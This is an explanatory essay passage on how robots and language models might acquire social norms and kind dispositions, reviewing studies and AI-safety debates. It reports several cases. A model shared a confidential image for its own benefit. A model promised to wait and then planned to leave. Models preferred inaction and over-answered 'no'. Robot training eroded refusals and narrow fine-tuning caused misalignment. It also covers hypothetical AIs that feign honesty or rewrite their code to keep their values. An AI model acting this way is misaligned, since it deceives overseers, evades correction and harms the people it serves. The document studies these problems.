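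More hours of data help. One developer found steady gains as its robot data grew from 3,000 hours to 20,000. Variety may matter more than quantity, as Google found in tests of an early robot model. Social experience is probably scarce even in the developer's 20,000 hours, because most of them show robots handling objects.

Learning manners from experience alone would therefore be slow. If an office robot meets 40 people a day and one of them visibly objects to something it does, it gets about 250 such lessons in a working year. The Pepper robot that learned to greet people had to act almost 14,000 times to learn when to use four types of action. A fleet of 96 office robots could collect 24,000 lessons in a year, but this would require pooling data from offices with different customs and recording many staff at work.

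Robots learn much faster from explanations. Sharrock and colleagues found that their models would steer the wheeled robot down stairs until someone told them, in one sentence, that it had wheels. After that they avoided stairs, although a model sometimes failed to recognise the stairs and drove over the edge while trying to photograph them. The researchers note that nobody could list every such limitation in advance. A workplace robot will probably learn general manners from text and explanations, and learn from its own experience what they leave out, such as how long people in that office take to answer a message.

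### Skill without a change in disposition

These robots gained a good deal of skill at work, but there is no evidence that any of them acquired a more considerate disposition. They were rewarded for sorting rubbish, making coffee and packaging phones, and the tests measured the same things. Some of the skill may also be fragile. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, whereas a disposition should persist through such changes.

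Amin and colleagues' model learns from both good and bad actions, and it performs well when its input includes the word "positive". If the word were "negative" instead, the model would presumably reproduce more of the bad actions. Its good performance therefore depends partly on a label that the developers supply, and a robot trained in the same way to be polite might be polite only when its input included the word "positive".

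Sharrock and colleagues came closer to testing a disposition. They made the model believe that its battery was running low and its charger was broken, then offered to fix the charger if the model shared an image of a confidential document on a colleague's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the image. The researchers suspect it may not have understood that the document was confidential, so the result could reflect poor visual understanding as much as a weak commitment to privacy. Whatever commitment the model had, it had not learned it in the office.

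A fairly simple experiment could test what a robot has learned at work. An espresso robot might learn to wait for customers to move because bumping into them spills the coffee. Researchers could then put lids on the cups so that bumping no longer causes spills. If the robot started pushing past people, it would have learned only to avoid spills. If it kept waiting, even with a queue building up and nobody scoring it, that would be some evidence of a disposition to wait for people.

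## What models trained mainly on text know about social behaviour

A robot built on a language model knows a good deal about manners before it meets anyone. If daily contact with people would add little to that knowledge, the argument for giving it a body has to be that such contact would improve its skills or disposition.

### How predicting text teaches norms

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word, given the words before it. In the first phase of training, developers show it real text and adjust it to reduce the loss

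L = −ln P(next word | the words before it).

Suppose a story describes a candidate who bursts out laughing in a job interview, and the next sentence begins "The panel stared". If the model gives "stared" a probability of 0.05, its loss on that word is about 3.0, compared with about 0.9 at a probability of 0.4. To improve across thousands of such stories, the model has to learn that laughing in an interview draws disapproval and laughing in a bar doesn't, although nobody has labelled either as a norm.

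Writing can also explain what a reaction means. The hallway coffee robot could not tell from its customers' smiles whether anything had gone wrong, because they smiled either way. A novelist who writes that the hostess winced because a guest had started eating gives the act, the reaction and the reason in one line. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) models human decisions as pattern completion and traces norms to conventional patterns of sanctioning. If that is right, predicting text is more like human norm learning than it looks, since writing contains many examples of people rebuking each other. But people rarely write about behaviour they take for granted, such as how far apart two strangers normally stand.

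Current models also learn from images, sound and the results of using tools, so "text alone" is a simplification. Even older models learned from some of these sources. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, note that GPT-4's pretraining included images and Gemini's included video. But people still chose this material, so the learning remains passive in Pezzulo and colleagues' sense, and the model learns nothing by moving.

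### Predicting what people find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well AI models know social norms. They paired 37 acts, such as laughing, whistling and talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, which gave 555 combinations. In their data, 555 Americans had each rated 50 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked each model to estimate the average rating for each combination. For every person and model, they calculated how far the answers were from the group's average.

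| Model | Average error, in points | People it beat | People it beat with whole-number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because they had to guess the average while the people gave their own opinions. If half the raters give an act 3 and half give it 7, the average is 5. A model that answers 5 is exactly right, while every rater is off by 2 points, even one who knows that opinion is divided. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison because they think a rating of appropriateness is largely a person's estimate of a shared standard, but they accept that future studies should give people and models the same task. The models' advantage over people is therefore uncertain, but an average error below one point on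 a ten-point scale is good even without the comparison.

Some of the mistakes suggest what the models missed. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43. Strimling and colleagues think people pictured hymn books and scripture, while the model treated reading as a private activity that might disturb a service. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds like a criticism, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. They also all rated kissing at the cinema too high, possibly because films and novels contain so much kissing.

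The models also tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. Comparing every model with the same slightly inaccurate human averages would produce a little of this correlation, but the averages' typical standard error of 0.32 points is too small to explain most of it. Strimling and colleagues suggest that fully understanding norms may require experience and a body as well as text. But similar training data would also produce similar mistakes. GPT-4.5's worst mistake, underrating waving to a friend in one's own room by 4.70 points, had also shrunk to between 0.13 and 1.13 points in the other three models, even though they had no bodies either.

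The test covers only American norms, and it describes the situation to the model in a few words. The corridor robot would have to work out for itself that the two teachers are having a serious conversation.

Models are less good at predicting how people respond after someone breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' and people's predictions of how offenders and observers would feel and act. People expected offenders to feel shame about 19% of the time, while closed models predicted 13 to 17% and open-source models 24 to 28%. Open-source models also overestimated observers' anger by up to 27%, and closed models overestimated the contempt that strangers and slight acquaintances would feel by up to 18%. People generally preferred restraint, whereas the models predicted more punishment and intervention. The models' answers also varied less than people's.

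Stories may be part of the reason that models trained mainly on text overestimate how often bystanders step in, because writers have little to say about an onlooker who does nothing. In a school, a robot that makes this error might reprimand a pupil for something a teacher would sensibly ignore.

### What the models know about touch and movement

Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, and others covered bodily experience, such as how much people experience a thing by smelling it or using their hands. The researchers asked how "human beings" experience each word, because questions about the model's own experience produced the reply that it had no body.

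The study compared how well a model's ratings matched a person's with how well two people's ratings matched each other. A model met the standard if it was not detectably worse than a person. GPT-4 met it for all seven general qualities, four of the six senses, and two of the five kinds of movement. GPT-3.5, which had trained only on text, met it for four of the general qualities and none of the senses or movements. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for use of the hands and arms.

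Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities that people associate with sight, and the strength of this association explained about 70% of the variation in the gains. It explained 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM, Google's text-only model. GPT-4 also improved on touch, which suggests that knowledge from one sense can carry over to another. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so images may not explain all of the improvement. The main tests used models from 2023, but DeepSeek-V3, a later model, did about as well as GPT-4.

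The qualities that text conveys well are probably the more important ones for manners. A robot needs to know that a funeral is sad and solemn, but it hardly needs to know how much mourners use their torsos. Knowledge of movement matters more when the robot hands someone a full cup or squeezes past a chair. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for models' weaker knowledge of movement, though their experiment doesn't show which is right. People may seldom describe their movements, in which case more video could fill the gap, or knowledge of movement may depend on moving, in which case a model would need a body to acquire it.

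Models learn inefficiently from text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years.

Philosophers have also long asked whether a system can understand a word without sensing what it refers to. A learner with nothing but text can connect "fragile" with "breaks easily" and "breaks" with "comes apart", but only ever explains words with more words. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that living things avoid this problem because they handle objects before they name them. Others reply that the text came from people who had handled objects, so its patterns preserve much of what those people learned. They point to people born blind, whose concepts of colour resemble those of sighted people in many ways, though they have never seen colour. A defender of sensory contact can answer that blind people still have touch, hearing and a body, to which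 they can relate words for things they cannot see. This is a fair answer, but it implies that partial contact may be enough, and models that learn from images and sound already have some.

### Where their moral choices differ from people's

Knowing what people approve of doesn't determine how a model will choose when values conflict. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people representative of the US population and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. In some dilemmas self-interest conflicted with the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and in others the best outcome conflicted with a moral rule.

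The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas about the common good, but almost all of the difference came from cases where the altruistic choice was to change nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. They also preferred inaction in dilemmas about moral rules, more strongly than people did.

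The models were also biased towards answering "no". The researchers asked some questions in opposite forms, so that a consistent person who says yes to one should say no to the other. People's choices shifted by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two forms, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. An office robot delivering post might see someone drop a pile of papers. If its software prompts a model with "Should I stop and help?", the answer may be no, but the answer to "Should I carry on with the delivery?" may also be no. Whether the robot helped would then depend on how a programmer had phrased the question. Cheung and colleagues found the same two biases with everyday dilemmas from Reddit, where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly.

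This preference for inaction does not necessarily contradict *Beyond Right and Wrong*, in which models overestimated how much people would intervene. Those models were predicting other people's behaviour, whereas Cheung and colleagues asked models to make or advise on decisions. A model may well expect others to confront an offender and still recommend doing nothing. The two studies also used different models and situations, so a direct comparison would need to test the same models on both tasks in the same situations.

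Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices could shift when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A disposition should not depend on how the options are labelled, so at least some of these choices did not reflect one. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not stand. Their result is a reason for caution about *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which compared 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. In that study, commercial models and the larger open ones came fairly close to human preferences, such as saving more lives, but newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones.

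### Social feedback without a body

To find the origin of the biases, Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one that Meta had trained to behave as a chatbot, and one called Centaur, which researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the other two did not. The biases therefore probably came from training the model to be a good assistant, rather than from the text it had learned to predict. This evidence comes from one family of models, and other companies train theirs differently.

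In a common form of this training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model to predict these preferences, and use its score r(y) for an answer y as the reward. They then adjust the language model's policy π to maximise

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy before this training and KL measures how far the new policy has moved from it. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

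π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ).

Suppose a user asks whether to interrupt a colleague who is talking to a parent, and the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, "wait" or "interrupt". Raters prefer "wait", so it scores 1 point more. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of "wait" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. But if the pretrained model had given "wait" a probability of only 0.1%, the same training would raise it to about 0.7%. Such feedback mostly strengthens or weakens tendencies the model has already learned from text. To teach a rare answer, developers need a bigger reward, a smaller β, or written examples of the answer they want.

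Training on people's ratings involves a little of the two-way exchange that advocates of embodied learning value, because a rater reacts to what the model wrote and the model changes. But raters often judge single answers and have no lasting relationship with the model. They can see that an answer reads well, but they usually never learn what happened to anyone who took its advice. Bartlett, by contrast, saw what each child did after the Plymouth robot spoke. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that people's ratings of answers are not enough to find and prevent biases like these.

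Xu and colleagues point out that the raters have bodies, so their preferences can carry some physical and social experience into the model. A rater who has cleaned up broken glass may mark down careless advice about it. Xu and colleagues think this adds little to what the model learned from text, but they acknowledge that companies publish too little about how they train their models for anyone to be sure.

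So feedback from people can change how a model without a body behaves across many dilemmas it wasn't trained on. This makes it harder to argue that only a robot could acquire a general tendency from social training. But nobody had wanted the tendency that the model acquired, which is less encouraging.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

In Butter-Bench, a model promised to wait until the user had taken the butter, then planned to leave after a moment. Other tests suggest that this kind of gap between what models say and what they do is common. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models harmful requests about images, asking them either to answer a question or to locate something in the picture, as a robot does before reaching for an object. On a set of robot-safety requests, the models refused 45.7% of the time when asked a question and 4.9% of the time when asked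 to locate something.

A model that would refuse to explain which bottle to add to someone's drink might still mark the position of the bleach, despite having learned that bleach is poisonous. Additional training raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to locate objects from 4.9% to 68.9%, although the training had not included that set of requests. The models then refused 97.2% of requests that would harm people, but only 64.0% of those that would damage property and 59.0% of those that would damage the robot. Further training without a body therefore narrowed the gap between explaining and locating considerably, which suggests that much of it came from how developers had trained the models.

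Refusals also seem to depend more on words than on what the model sees. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports tests of ten models on combinations of harmful and innocent requests and pictures. Five of the ten refused openly harmful requests more than 90% of the time, whatever the picture showed. When the request was innocent and the picture harmful, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refused 90.7% of harmful requests without a picture but 76.9% with a harmful picture. In about half the cases where the picture changed its response, the model mentioned the picture before complying.

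Low refusal rates for innocently worded requests are partly desirable, because someone may have a good reason to ask about a disturbing photograph. The pattern is more worrying in a robot. If a pupil says "pour that in here", the words are not alarming, and only the label on the bottle shows the danger.

### What robot training does to the model underneath

Researchers could test whether a body changes a model's dispositions by training one copy of a model on a robot's encounters with people, training another copy on the same encounters as text and video, and giving both the same tests. No such comparison appears to have been published. There also seems to be no direct test of whether ordinary robot training weakens a model's refusals. That test should be easier to run, since it only requires giving the model the same harmful requests before and after training.

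Training a model on robot data can severely damage its other abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-VL, a small vision-language model, trained solely on recordings of robot movements. Its score on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary questions about pictures did not prevent the decline. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so even a model that guesses should score far above zero. The trained model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and it may still have recognised the objects.

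In a future test of refusals, a researcher might mistake a model's lost ability to answer in words for a loss of scruples, since the model could no longer refuse in words either. The researcher could also mistake a robot's standing still for a refusal to do something harmful, when the robot had only failed to understand the instruction.

Robot training need not do this much damage. Engineers call the problem catastrophic forgetting, and Hancock, in *From Vision-Language Models to Robot Control*, explains that it often affects visual reasoning and the use of several languages. In *Actions as Language* (2025), he and his colleagues rewrote robot movements as descriptions in ordinary language, so that the new training data resembled what the model already knew. They could then train it with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

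W′ = W + BA.

If W is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, it has 16 million entries. With a rank of 16, B is 4,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,000, so the correction has only 128,000 entries. They report that this preserved most of the model's earlier abilities while teaching it to control a robot. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2026) also describes ways to recover visual and language abilities after training on actions. Neither result shows that the model's manners or refusals survive, but it is reasonable to test whether a method that preserves its languages also preserves them.

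*HazardArena* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct. It paired safe tasks with unsafe ones that require similar movements, and trained four robot models on the safe tasks only. As the robots got better at the safe tasks, they also carried out more of the unsafe ones. This could be because they gained the ability to do both, as a robot that learns to pour water can then also pour bleach. That is a simpler explanation than the training having eroded their restraint. The result doesn't show that the models had more restraint before, but it does show that a model's restraint in conversation doesn't automatically extend to its new physical skills.

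Training on harmful material has a clearer effect. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval trained the vision-language model Gemma3-4B on a narrow set of harmful examples, and it began to behave badly on unrelated tasks. The problem grew with the rank of the correction, and at rank 128 their measure of misaligned behaviour reached about 71 in tests with images and 41 in tests with text alone. They did not train the model to control a robot, and ordinary demonstrations, such as those of making espresso, are not harmful material. But a robot that learns from pupils might be trained on harmful examples if they encourage it to misbehave, and a school that tested it afterwards only with questions, without images, could miss much of the damage.

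## Whether a good upbringing is enough

When people first hear that it is hard to make an AI kind, many suggest raising it like a child in a loving family. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger and colleagues (2015) made a version of this proposal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They argue that an AGI would start with little knowledge and few resources, like a baby, so researchers could give it any upbringing they liked, including one meant to prevent rebellion.

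The proposal assumes that children become kind mainly through their upbringing, and that a machine would respond to that upbringing as a child does.

### What upbringing does for children

In a published debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes how children are often said to learn morals. A child steals something, and the parents punish the child. The child could conclude "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and the punishment fits both lessons equally well. Most children come to dislike stealing itself, while a few learn only to avoid being caught.

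The research on orphanages shows that upbringing matters at the extremes, but differences between ordinary families may matter much less. In a comment on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, reads the research on heredity as showing that almost nothing parents do, within the typical range, affects what kind of adult their child becomes. He thinks this is because the rewards a child learns from arise in its own head. A parent can withhold dessert now and then, but a child who enjoys defiance gets a small reward for every defiant thought, perhaps hundreds of times a day.

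This is a strong claim, and Byrnes gives no figures for it. But if he is right, a robot's designers can do more than the comparison with parents suggests, because they can write the reward themselves.

### The machinery behind a child's response

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for decades that people wrongly expect AI to share human psychology. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) analysed how the two were likely to differ. His best-known argument about upbringing, which he repeated to Alexander, concerns animals that grow a thicker coat in cold weather. Such an animal needs something that senses cold and something that links the sensor to its fur, so it needs more innate machinery than an animal that grows a thick coat in any weather. Someone who saw only the cold and the fur might still think the cold alone had thickened the coat.

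Yudkowsky thinks people misunderstand kindness because they can see the affectionate parents and the kind child, but not the machinery that turns one into the other. Language is similar. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of simplified languages develop a fully grammatical one, so they are not just copying what they hear. But the chimpanzee Gua, who was raised much like the human infant Donald Kellogg, never learned to speak.

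The argument shows that a child's response to kindness needs some innate basis, but not how specific that basis has to be. Yudkowsky's evidence on this is weaker. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, from the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the failed Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man". But the attempt had no comparison group, and Soviet citizens often had good reasons to look after themselves, whatever their schools had taught them.

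Byrnes also cites a card puzzle. Each card has a number on one side and a colour on the other, and people have to say which cards they must turn over to check that every even number has red on the back. Most do badly, but they do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. Some psychologists take this as evidence of an innate ability to detect cheats. Byrnes suggests that the drinking rule is easier simply because it makes sense. Another reader tried the puzzle on an early language model, text-davinci-003, which failed the abstract version in all ten attempts but solved a version about hands on hot stoves in nine out of ten. Nobody is cheating in the stove version, so a cheat detector would not explain the improvement. The model may have picked up the pattern from human writing, but the puzzle is still poor evidence for a specific moral instinct.

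A more important question is whether engineers could build the machinery themselves. Yudkowsky estimates that its design takes up only 7.5 megabytes, assuming that 90% of the human genome's roughly 750 megabytes does nothing and a tenth of the rest wires the brain. Alexander asked why engineers couldn't copy this design. Yudkowsky replied that nothing like current training methods would turn a huge neural network into something like an evolved human. Several readers, and Byrnes, thought this missed the point, since Alexander could have meant that engineers would write the 7.5 megabytes themselves. Byrnes thinks those megabytes mostly specify learning algorithms and rewards, which AI developers already write. He thinks the difficulty is that nobody yet knows which ones to write.

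### Social instincts plus life experience

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. The Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain, learns from scratch during a person's life. The much smaller Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives. He summarises his proposal for a brain-like AGI as a formula, which he calls somewhat oversimplified:

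appropriate social instincts + appropriate life experience = prosocial goals and values.

Suppose a school robot is making a delivery when it passes a crying pupil (all figures here are invented). It gets a reward of 1 for delivering on time and 0.7 for delivering late, and stopping would make it late. It predicts that stopping would improve the pupil's mood by 0.6. Its designers have also given it a sympathy reward, equal to the improvement in mood times a number s. Stopping is then worth 0.7 + 0.6s and carrying on is worth 1, so the robot stops if s is above 0.5.

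If s is 0, the robot never stops, even if it has watched kind teachers for years and can predict exactly how much better the pupil would feel if it did. It has learned about kindness but has no reason to act on what it knows. If a teacher's approval also earned it a reward, it might stop, but only when a teacher was in the corridor.

Experience matters too. A robot with s at 1 that had never learned how to comfort anyone might expect to improve the pupil's mood by only 0.2. Stopping would then be worth 0.9, so it would carry on. In this example, instincts and experience act more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added, because neither achieves anything without the other.

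Byrnes thinks raising an AGI in a loving family would probably work once it had the right instincts, but he doubts that this is necessary or practical. If a machine could learn 1,000 times as fast as a brain, it could get about twenty years' experience in a week. Three thousand hours of live conversation would take another four months, even without a break, so developers who skipped the conversations would finish far ahead. Having several copies talk to different people at once would save time, but Byrnes would still prefer the machine to learn mostly by watching videos of people, with live contact as a supplement. He points to anthropological evidence that explicit teaching is rare in most cultures, where children learn a great deal by watching.

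### When the robot leaves school

A robot that keeps learning after it leaves school may lose what it learned there. Byrnes compares this to children who behave as their parents wish while they live at home, then move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. He says that, as a first approximation, designers should mostly disregard an AGI's childhood, because he expects an AGI that keeps learning to settle into whatever behaviour best satisfies its innate rewards in its current environment.

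He then qualifies this considerably. People from different cultures and religions grow up with different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect does lasting damage. An AGI might also act on its early values before later experience could change them, perhaps by doing something irreversible or by rewriting its own code to keep those values. He concludes that the childhood environment is worth designing carefully after all.

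Alexander suggested how early lessons might last. A five-year-old who tries to steal biscuits usually gets caught, even when they think they won't be, so "never steal" works better for the child than "don't steal if you'll get caught". By the time the child is clever enough to steal undetected, they have stopped testing the rule. If this happens in machines, designers should teach a robot honesty while it is still too clumsy to deceive anyone. Byrnes thinks lessons rarely last in this way, except in cases such as childhood phobias. He points out that adults behave differently in different company, and sometimes return to childhood roles when they visit their families.

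Designers could stop the robot learning when it leaves school, as the Plymouth researchers did once they had trained their tutoring robot. No later pupil could then corrupt it. But Byrnes warns that as a system's understanding of the world changes, values it learned earlier may no longer mean what its teachers intended.

### Whether training can replace instinct

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, training data and training procedure matter more than basic design. He thinks relatively few kinds of mind work well, so capable systems tend to become alike. Accurate image-recognition networks, for example, tend to develop similar detectors for curves. He expects values to converge too, because any civilisation advanced enough to build computers has to cooperate on a large scale. He thinks even octopuses would have reasonably human values if they had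 invented modern AI.

The step from cooperation to kindness is the weakest part of this argument. Viteri acknowledges that a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might cooperate very well internally, and he leaves that problem for later. He also expects AI to become clever before it becomes wise, and to later regret having killed people when it was young. If he is right, a school could not rely on this process to make its robots safe in time.

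In the comments, Byrnes asked him what kind of AI he had in mind. Suppose a chess program wanders round a loving family's house until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. It would not have had anything like a childhood, even though it lived in a child's home. A human child plays with others largely because it wants to, and someone would have to give the program that motive. A model trained only to predict what people say would also differ from a child. It would output "I'm hungry" where a person would probably say it, and would learn to ignore a hunger signal of its own because the signal doesn't help it predict anyone's words.

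Viteri concedes that a programmer has to put something in, but thinks a little is enough. The programmer would design how the model interacts with its surroundings and learns from what it observes, without writing down what is right and wrong. Viteri thinks a body is probably irrelevant, and Byrnes is willing to set that question aside, since children who cannot move their arms or legs can grow up to be lovely adults. They disagree about how much motivation the programmer must supply.

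Evidence from language models partly supports Viteri's view. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama models suggests that training can give a model a tendency that shows up across many dilemmas, without anyone giving it human instincts. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, adds that models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes their motives more likely to involve those concepts. But he accepts that a model can understand honesty without caring about it. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes the same distinction, using the example of an AI that imitates a drunk person without getting drunk.

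A school might not care whether a robot's kindness is real or imitated, as long as the robot is kind even when nobody is watching and even when kindness makes its other goals harder to achieve.

### Raising a model on text

Aydin and colleagues want to build values into a language model from the start of training. They argue that developers now teach skills first and then add values as a thin layer that users can strip off fairly easily. They expect values would be harder to separate from facts if every fact in the training data appeared in a story that also conveyed values. For example, a lesson on forestry would come from a grandfather who also talks about looking after the land.

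They would have an existing AI assistant rewrite the text, since there is too much for people to rewrite, and train the new model only on the result. They accept that users can trick current assistants into misbehaving, but point out that nobody would be trying to trick this one while it worked. That addresses deliberate attacks, but the assistant could still have faults of its own, such as the bias towards inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in several models. The new model might learn this bias from the rewritten text, and if Aydin and colleagues are right that values learned early become deeply ingrained, the bias would then be harder to remove.

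One of their sample dialogues also shows how easily such a text could teach the wrong lesson. In it, the grandfather says that if you are kind to others, they will be kind to you, and the model's "I" agrees. This is a reason to be kind only to people who can return the favour, so a robot that took it literally would have no reason to help a pupil it would never meet again.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik offers a better model of kindness in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*. She points out that care is often one-sided, as when a father looks after a helpless baby. The carer comes to count the baby's interests among their own, rather than striking a bargain with it. She suggests that caregivers could help give AI the right goals, because they already bring up independent beings who mostly share their values.

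Gopnik doesn't claim that a machine would respond to care as a child does. She argues that both children and their carers bring sophisticated mental abilities to the relationship, so Yudkowsky could accept most of what she says about families. She also thinks children should be able to change or even reject the values they inherit, because each generation faces a new environment. A school probably wouldn't want a robot to do this, though it might welcome it in its pupils.

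### Installing the drives first

Jilk and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, argue that it makes sense to reason from human behaviour when an AGI imitates the essential computations of the human brain. They would build in basic drives that promote social interaction, then raise the system among people. They suggest that such drives may be needed for intelligence to develop at all, as well as to make it friendly.

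This answers Yudkowsky's objection in principle, but it depends on knowing how human drives work. One of the paper's co-authors has since given up on the approach. He doubts that anyone will copy the instincts, which he considers tricky to reverse-engineer. He also thinks humans behave well partly because of the society around them, which an AGI would not share.

### What each view predicts about a school robot

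Suppose a robot spends a year among kind staff, then starts working evenings alone on a tight schedule. These writers mostly have much more capable systems in mind, so the predictions below extend their arguments to a case they don't discuss.

| View | After the year at school | On the evening shift |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | It knows what staff approve of, but has gained no motive to be kind | It helps only if that serves its existing goals |
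| Byrnes | It has become kinder only if it began with suitable social rewards | Its habits drift towards whatever the new job rewards |
| Jilk and colleagues | It has become kinder if its designers first installed social drives | Those drives continue to support its kindness |
| Viteri | It has become kinder if the training was well designed, with or without a body | It stays kind if it has learned to value cooperation |
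| Gopnik | It may have taken on some of the staff's values | It may revise them to suit the new situation |
| Aydin and colleagues | It has changed little, because its values came from its earlier training text | It keeps those values |

Researchers could test some of these predictions by giving half of a group of robots a sympathy reward, then splitting each half evenly between classes where staff were kind and classes where staff ignored one another's troubles. Byrnes would expect the kind staff to improve only the robots with the sympathy reward, whereas Viteri would expect them to improve the others too. Researchers could then move all the robots to the same evening job and let only some keep learning, to test whether later experience undoes the improvement.

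### Human-like does not mean safe

A robot whose upbringing made it thoroughly human-like might still be unsafe, because humans can be spiteful and domineering. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that expectations about the safety of AGI should draw much more on what is known about animals and humans, the only general intelligences that exist. On that basis, a human-like robot might be no safer than a person, and ordinary people with normal social instincts have taken part in slavery and genocide.

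Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers which drives to copy. He describes four:

| Drive | What feels rewarding |
|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend's happiness |
| Approval | A friend thinking well of oneself |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy's suffering |
| Provocation | Upsetting an enemy, for instance by picking a fight |

In his theory, the last two are the reverse of the first two and apply to enemies, though he suspects that different groups of brain cells control them. A designer could therefore leave out spite by making the machine treat everyone as a friend. It could still stand up to a bully, out of sympathy for the victim.

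But Byrnes is not sure that spite could be removed without side effects. People understand each other's feelings partly by briefly simulating them, so a machine that could not feel spite might fail to recognise it in others. A school robot, for example, might mistake bullying for play. Byrnes suggests that designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the machine to recognise emotions.

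The wish to dominate may be harder to leave out. Byrnes thinks the drive to feel feared has its own circuit, which designers could choose not to copy. But he traces the desire for status to the approval drive, which also leads people to follow norms and take pride in being honest. Without that drive, a machine might have little besides sympathy, and a very powerful machine that wanted only to maximise happiness might strap everyone to tables and drug them. Byrnes thinks sympathy should be able to have some effect without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know how strong it would need to be.

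A machine that learns from approval can also easily learn the wrong lesson. Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people react immediately to how it comes across. He also worries that people behave well partly because they might get caught, a fear that a machine far more powerful than people wouldn't have. After arguing both sides, he concludes that a machine can stay honest and kind even when it is much more powerful than people, but only if its designers set up its motives in the right way. The danger is smaller with a school robot as long as staff can watch it and switch it off.

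Carlsmith questions whether safe AI needs human-like motives. He wants AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to go rogue, and he thinks a system with strange motives could do both reliably enough. He points out that image-recognition systems make some mistakes no human would make, yet can still be reliable enough to use. For a school, this suggests testing whether a robot refuses to hurt a pupil, even when told to, before worrying whether it feels sympathy.

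Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AI that is smarter than people and has alien motives, and he accepts that such motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict. A teacher can often guess what a jealous child will do next, but would find it much harder to predict a robot whose motives were unlike any person's.

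## Robots with needs of their own and the link to empathy

Byrnes would build concern for others directly into a machine's rewards. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and several colleagues think this concern could develop from something more basic, the machine's need to look after a body that can break down.

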